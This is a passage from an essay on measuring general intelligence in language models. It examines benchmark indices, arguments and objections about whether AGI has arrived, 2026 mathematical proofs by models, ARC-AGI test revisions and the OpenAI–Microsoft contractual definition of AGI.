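Gaming can be a common cause too. Developers advertise their models with much the same list of benchmarks, and practices such as training on material that resembles test questions or choosing the version with the best scores can inflate every score on the list. Suppose a model with a true capability of 150 takes several benchmarks that all have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, so it should score 50% on each. If the developer raises one score to 90%, a simple fit of the formula would overestimate the model's capability by about 2 points with four benchmarks and by 0.4 with twenty. But if the developer raises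 every score to 60%, the estimate would be about 2 points too high however many benchmarks there are.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which limits developers' ability to report only their best results, but this can't remove the effect of training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training. If so, the index understates the gap between their models and the leading commercial ones.

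The general factor may still be the best single summary of how good a model is, even if it reflects size and broad training data as well as some real common ability. It is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that researchers can rule out explanations such as size and training data, and so far they have mostly studied size.

### Abilities outside the pool

A factor can reflect only the tests that go into it. If 30 out of 40 benchmarks involve mathematics or programming, the general factor will mostly describe those skills. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out leaderboards that rank models by votes. These choices are reasonable, but an ability that nobody has found a convenient way to grade will not affect a model's ECI.

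People are also hard to place on the scale. Most people do very well on simple visual puzzles but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have had the opposite pattern. In the ECI formula, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no single number can place a person above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science. Adding more dimensions solves this problem but gives up the single ranking. The problem is smaller when comparing models with each other, because developers train them in similar ways and they tend to have similar strengths as a result.

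Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful models are at work. Benchmark makers often design tests to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the tests. Hong and colleagues tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

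### Predicting results on new tasks

The work tasks also provide a check on the index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra ranked highest in Lee's comparison, so the index identified the models that would lead on a very different kind of test. But it did not indicate how good their work would be. After Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks come from one small organisation, and other jobs may be easier or harder to automate.

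A more thorough check would use a benchmark released after the index values had been fixed. Testers would use scores from a few models to estimate the new benchmark's difficulty and slope, then predict the other models' scores. Because newer and larger models usually do better, the index would have to predict scores more accurately than simple alternatives, such as each model's release date, its size where that is known, or its score on the most similar existing benchmark. Kearns's predictions for omitted tasks are a partial version of this check, but tasks from one collection resemble one another much more than they resemble ordinary office work.

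Successfully predicting performance on tasks unlike those in the pool would be good evidence that the general factor describes something broader than preparation for familiar benchmarks. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, successful predictions also made the thermometer trustworthy. Few such predictions support the ECI so far, and most of them concern other tests of language models.

Prediction alone would still not settle the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, since scores on a new test would also be predictable if it drew on the same small abilities as earlier tests. But researchers can train a model on one kind of task and see which other scores change, an experiment that is hardly possible with people. If training improved a single general ability, scores should rise even on very different tasks, whereas in Thomson's account they should rise mainly on tasks that share small abilities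 with the trained one.

The training experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues look more like the second pattern, since practice seemed to help mainly with similar tasks. But the researchers did not design them to answer this question. Even if a general ability exists, training on a narrow task might be a poor way to raise it. The most informative experiment would therefore compare narrow training with changes meant to improve the model as a whole.

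## From benchmark scores to claims of general intelligence

People who believe that a machine is already generally intelligent seldom rely on a single index or test. They point to a wide range of results and argue that general intelligence explains them best. The argument has three premises:

1. The system scores at human level on these tests.
2. The tests measure general intelligence.
3. No rival explanation of the scores is as good.

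If all three premises are true, the system is probably generally intelligent. The conclusion is only probable because nobody can observe a construct directly. Someone who took Boring's slogan literally would need only the first premise, but the conclusion would then add no information beyond the scores.

### The case that AGI has arrived

An early version of the argument appeared in March 2023 in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4. They suspected that the model had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they invented many tasks of their own. In the best-known one, they asked the model to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude but recognisable. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, the model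 put it in the right place. They judged the model by the definition that fifty-two professors had signed, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI, although it planned badly and made simple arithmetic mistakes. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in the magazine Noema that AGI was already here. They pointed to breadth more than to high scores. One model could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. They compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now call the first general-purpose electronic computer, though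 it was slow and awkward to use. On this view a system can be general but bad at many things, so the first premise needs only a modest standard of performance.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more demanding case in Nature in early 2026. They assembled evidence in three tiers instead of looking for one decisive test. Erika Johnson describes the tiers in an account for UC San Diego.

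| Tier | Evidence | Did leading models meet it in early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and not required |

Eddy Chen and colleagues don't require the superhuman tier because almost no one would meet it. They also argue that many features of human thought aren't essential to intelligence, and that we judge other people's intelligence on the same kind of accumulating evidence.

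At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority notes that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Nobody can check Brockman's claim, because he named no standard that Astra had met.

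The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that the model seemed to be a genuine advance, and was especially pleased that it wrote down the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games as symbols, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence, despite the benchmark's name. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked. He expected the system to do best where answers can be checked and to run into trouble on open-ended real-world tasks, though he called his response very tentative. Marcus accepted the scores but disputed what people inferred from them, so his objections concern the second and third premises.

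### Human level, but at what?

The first premise is well supported for examinations and puzzles. The best models get nearly full marks on benchmarks that most people would fail, and they outscore the average person on ARC-AGI-2. The premise is weaker for work. The best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standards on the tasks its staff regularly do, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task.

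*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Eddy Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that has acquired more specific meanings. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An adult with no job skills has general intelligence in the ordinary sense but would fail that standard. Conversation and olympiad medals may therefore be good evidence that a system has this ordinary kind of general intelligence without settling whether it meets the charter's definition.

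### Whether weak tests add up

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that the validity of a series of tests depends on the validity of the tests in it. If no single benchmark has been shown to measure general intelligence, they say, a series of benchmarks can't support a claim about it either, because its tiers don't all measure the same property.

This goes too far, because test results that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence together. A doctor may diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray. These are different properties, and each is weak evidence alone, but together they can be convincing because one illness would explain them all. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass each of ten tests with a probability of 90%, and a system without general intelligence would pass each with a probability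 of 45%. If the results are otherwise independent, passing all ten multiplies the odds in favour of general intelligence by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The calculation depends heavily on which alternative explanation it assumes. Suppose the alternative is a system whose developers prepared it separately for each kind of test. That system would also pass each test about 90% of the time, so ten passes, or even a hundred, would not change the odds between the two explanations. The objection therefore holds for a large set of similar benchmarks, but not for evidence in general. A test helps if general intelligence and special preparation would lead to different results on it, and one such test can be worth more than fifty that either system would pass.

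Existing tests also tend to miss some abilities that people need at work. In Science News' 2025 article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein of METR doubts that passing a bar exam or a medical exam guarantees expert performance in messy conditions. According to the article, most tests set a separate problem with a known answer. People at work often have to notice that there is a problem, decide whether it is solvable, and know when to give up. If every test in a collection supplies the problem, even a perfect record is little evidence of those abilities. Some of the article's examples of what AI can't do are out of date, but this criticism still applies to most benchmarks.

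Subasioglu and Subasioglu's second argument, which they consider stronger, is that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material, and the tester can't separate the two. Nobody thinks an adult is unintelligent for failing questions about a subject they have never studied. This is close to Chollet's complaint about measuring skill, and it is a serious problem for any test on published material. The argument is weaker when no amount of exposure could have supplied the answer. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also cited leading systems' very low scores on ARC-AGI-2 to show that success on the older puzzles didn't carry over, but leading models have since nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2.

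### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's conversation machine, described in a 1981 paper, is the extreme case of a system that behaves correctly for the wrong reason. Block imagined programmers writing out every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

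Block knew that nobody could build the machine. If a judge could make only a million different sensible remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁸⁴ possible sequences after 14 turns, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But he only needed to imagine the machine to argue that intelligence can't simply *mean* the capacity to behave in a certain way, since two systems could behave identically while only one of them was working anything out.

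Block's example is much weaker as an objection to using behaviour as evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber pointed out in 2007 that a machine of any realistic size can't be a lookup table for long conversations. If it keeps giving sensible answers, it must be computing them from something far more compact, which requires some ability to generalise. Since Block's machine would be too large to fit in the universe, a defender of the third premise can dismiss it as a rival explanation.

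That defence doesn't work for a fixed benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so a complete answer key needs 396 bits, or about 50 bytes. Any language model could store that, along with the answers to every other published multiple-choice benchmark. Block's objection therefore matters more for the tests people usually cite than for the open-ended questioning he had in mind. This is a good reason to invent new tasks, as "Sparks" did, although its informal method made the results hard to compare with anything else.

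### Looking inside the machine

A system that doesn't use a giant lookup table could still produce a good answer in many ways. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that there are hard limits to what behaviour can reveal about intelligence, and that researchers should stop chasing high scores and uncover the mechanisms that produce them.

The usual reply is that we credit other people with intelligence based on their behaviour alone. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he wrote that we politely assume everyone thinks instead of arguing endlessly about other minds. People judged each other's intelligence for thousands of years before anyone knew about neurons. Eddy Chen and colleagues concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, but maintain that the models should still be judged on performance.

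The reply shows that we can't require a full account of the mechanism, because then nobody would qualify, but the mechanism can still matter. We know a lot about how other people produce their answers, even without examining their brains. They have the same kind of brain as we do, they learned from a few decades of experience, and they can't have read a million practice papers. This is why a short conversation with a stranger is so informative. We also change our minds when we learn something unusual about the mechanism. If an examiner discovers that a candidate who gave brilliant answers was wearing an earpiece, the answers are just as good, but they are no longer evidence of the candidate's ability. We treat people's behaviour as evidence that other facts can outweigh, and it seems reasonable to treat machines' behaviour the same way.

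Findings about mechanisms need interpretation too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another supplied the last digit from a memorised pattern for numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. The model relied partly on memorisation, as people do when they memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, but it neither recalled the whole sum nor used the school method. Whether this counts as understanding addition depends on a standard that tracing cannot provide.

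The same experiment gives reason for caution about the evidence that pleased Marcus. ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. But a model's written rules, like its explanation of a sum, need not match the computation that chooses its next move. Astra's rules probably have some influence on its moves, since the model can reread its notes on later turns. An experimenter could test this by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether the moves change.

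Subasioglu and Subasioglu go further and propose defining true intelligence by its internal organisation. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way people do. They prefer human-like intelligence as a goal mainly because a definition based on performance doesn't specify what researchers should build. That may be a good reason to organise research differently, but it isn't evidence that existing models lack intelligence. If aeronautical engineers had defined flight by the organisation of a bird's wing, they would have known what to build, but aeroplanes would not have counted as flying.

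Studies of a model's internal mechanisms help the argument most when they test specific rival explanations of its scores. They might show that the model retrieves a stored solution to one problem but works out the solution to another, or that it uses the same internal machinery to plan a journey and a proof. Evidence of shared machinery across very different tasks would support the claim of generality in a way that scores can't.

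### The mathematics of 2026

Proofs of open problems avoid several of the difficulties with benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, Astra helped improve the best known result on gaps between primes, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. None of these answers could have leaked, because they weren't known beforehand. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is also the kind of achievement that tests of mathematical ability are supposed to predict, so nobody has to ask whether it is a valid measure of that ability.

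These results rule out the idea that the models only repeat what they have read, or that high scores on hard mathematics benchmarks come entirely from leaked questions. The proofs may even reach the superhuman tier that Eddy Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary, at least in one field. That depends on whether "revolutionary" includes settling an old question or only inventing a theory that leads people to ask new ones.

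The mathematics results are weaker evidence of breadth. The problems come from different branches of mathematics, so the ability isn't confined to one narrow specialty. But mathematics is unusually well suited to training, because a proof is either valid or invalid and software can often check it. A developer can have a model attempt enormous numbers of problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Few other fields allow this. For example, no program can grade attempts to calm an angry customer or choose a good research question at that scale. Marcus expects models to do best where answers can be checked, which fits both the mathematics results and the weaker results on Epoch AI's office tasks.

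It is only partly fair to compare the proofs to Deep Blue's victory at chess, as a sceptic might, because Deep Blue could do nothing else of note. According to Axios's account of the launch, OpenAI presents Astra as one model that can work on prime numbers, format a legal contract, build a 3D game and book a tennis court. Companies select demonstrations to impress, but millions of people do use such models for unrelated purposes.

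If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be overwhelming evidence of general intelligence. We would expect them to be able to follow a complicated film or learn a new board game, because these abilities go together in people. The same proof from a machine would be excellent evidence of deep reasoning in a domain with clear rules, and it would make broad ability more likely. Researchers would still need to test the other abilities directly, because they may not go together in machines.

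### Low scores can mislead too

Sceptics often conclude that a system isn't generally intelligent because it fails a test of general intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this inference can mislead. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games, which OpenAI contrasted with the model's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The score was low partly because the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI also pointed out that the model had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ended. That result makes a general inability to learn new games less plausible, though it is imperfect evidence because the game is a sequel and the web is full of advice about the original.

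A low score is evidence of a missing ability only if the test gave the test-taker a fair chance to show it. A deaf child's failure on a spoken intelligence test shows that the test was unsuitable. Language models have failed in comparable ways. Science News mentions models that could answer PhD-level science questions but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so they don't directly receive the individual letters they are asked to count. The failure mattered to anyone who wanted letters counted, but it provided very little evidence about the models' reasoning.

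Not every failure can be explained away like this. Even with its reasoning kept, Sol did worse on the public games than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The low official score exaggerated a real weakness. A good way to tell whether an obstacle in the test or a missing ability caused a low score is to remove the suspected obstacle and run the test again, as OpenAI did. If the score hardly changes after several such attempts, a missing ability becomes the best explanation.

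The way designers choose questions can also make a machine look worse than it is. Suppose people and a machine each solve 900 of 1,000 tasks but fail on different ones. If the designer keeps only the 100 tasks that the machine failed, the machine will score 0% on the new test and people 100%. The test correctly identifies 100 tasks the machine can't do, but a reader who takes it as a general comparison will conclude that people are far ahead, even though the two were equal on the original tasks. Humanity's Last Exam began with a filter of this kind, although its questions are hard for people as well. Such tests are valuable for finding weaknesses, but they are poor estimates of how a machine compares with people overall because the questions were selected based on the machine's results. A company's list of its model's ten best results has the same problem.

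### When changing the test is fair

Benchmark makers usually respond to a high score by writing a harder test, which believers in AGI see as moving the goalposts. Scientific American illustrates this complaint with a thought experiment. A friend of the author suggests taking one of today's models back to 1995 and asking people there to judge it, and thinks most of them would call its intelligence humanlike or better.

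People in 1995 would probably have called today's language models generally intelligent, but they had never seen a fluent program fail at simple tasks. They would have assumed, as we do with strangers, that anyone who can explain quantum mechanics can also keep track of an appointment. The thought experiment shows that the standard has changed, but not that the change was unreasonable, since people have since learned which abilities a program can have without others.

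Revising a test is a correction when there is a reason, apart from the machine's success, to think that a system could pass the old test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Block published his objection to the Turing test in 1981, more than forty years before a language model passed the test. Someone who had always accepted his argument was not changing the rules by giving the test little weight in 2025. A critic does deserve suspicion if they said for years that only real understanding could produce a new proof, then dropped that standard without explanation once a machine produced one.

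It also helps if critics commit to specific tasks in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about AI's ability to do ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from learning an unfamiliar video game to writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Neither side can quietly replace a task after losing it, though the list isn't a validated test of general intelligence and people may argue over what counts as success.

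The ARC-AGI series is harder to judge, because its new versions can look like a textbook case of moving the goalposts but follow Chollet's stated rule for stopping: AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version is another attempt to find such tasks, and the series was always meant to continue until the attempts failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced both that o3 had done remarkably well on the first version and that a second version, "easy for humans, harder for AI", was on its way.

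The rule is a sensible guide to what machines lack, but a poor test of whether they are generally intelligent. A machine could surpass people at nearly everything and still fail because of a single kind of puzzle that suits human eyesight. People don't have to meet the equivalent standard, even though tasks that are simple for computers and hard for people are very easy to find. Nobody can prove that every puzzle easy for people and hard for machines has been found, so in practice the series will end when its designers stop looking.

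People who complain about moving goalposts tend to leave out the changes that favour machines. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and repairing a car. When robotics fell behind, many people narrowed the term to tasks done at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. The ARC Prize Foundation also changed its testing rules, which raised OpenAI's scores. There were decent reasons for both changes, and judging any revision fairly means considering the reasons for it, whichever side it helps.

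### What depended on the label

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technologies, and those rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies dealt with this condition. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but its phrase "most economically valuable work" is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

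According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI by profit instead of ability. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, and accountants could more or less apply it, but it had nothing to do with intelligence because the figure came from the terms of an investment.

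OpenAI (2025) announced another approach that October, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The announcement didn't specify what test the panel would use, and the experts would have faced the same disagreements about definitions that researchers have. Six months later, the companies changed the terms again (OpenAI, 2026).

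| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, regardless of progress in technology, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
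| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | API access exclusive to Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Allowed for all products |

Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive position. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had one to find that it hadn't. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever controls the definition of AGI controls when people can announce its arrival, which affects company valuations and regulation. The contract was an unusually direct example of this, and having an independent panel verify the declaration was a reasonable protection against the conflict of interest.

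The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. In September, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman confirmed that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to a panel of experts, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use freely.
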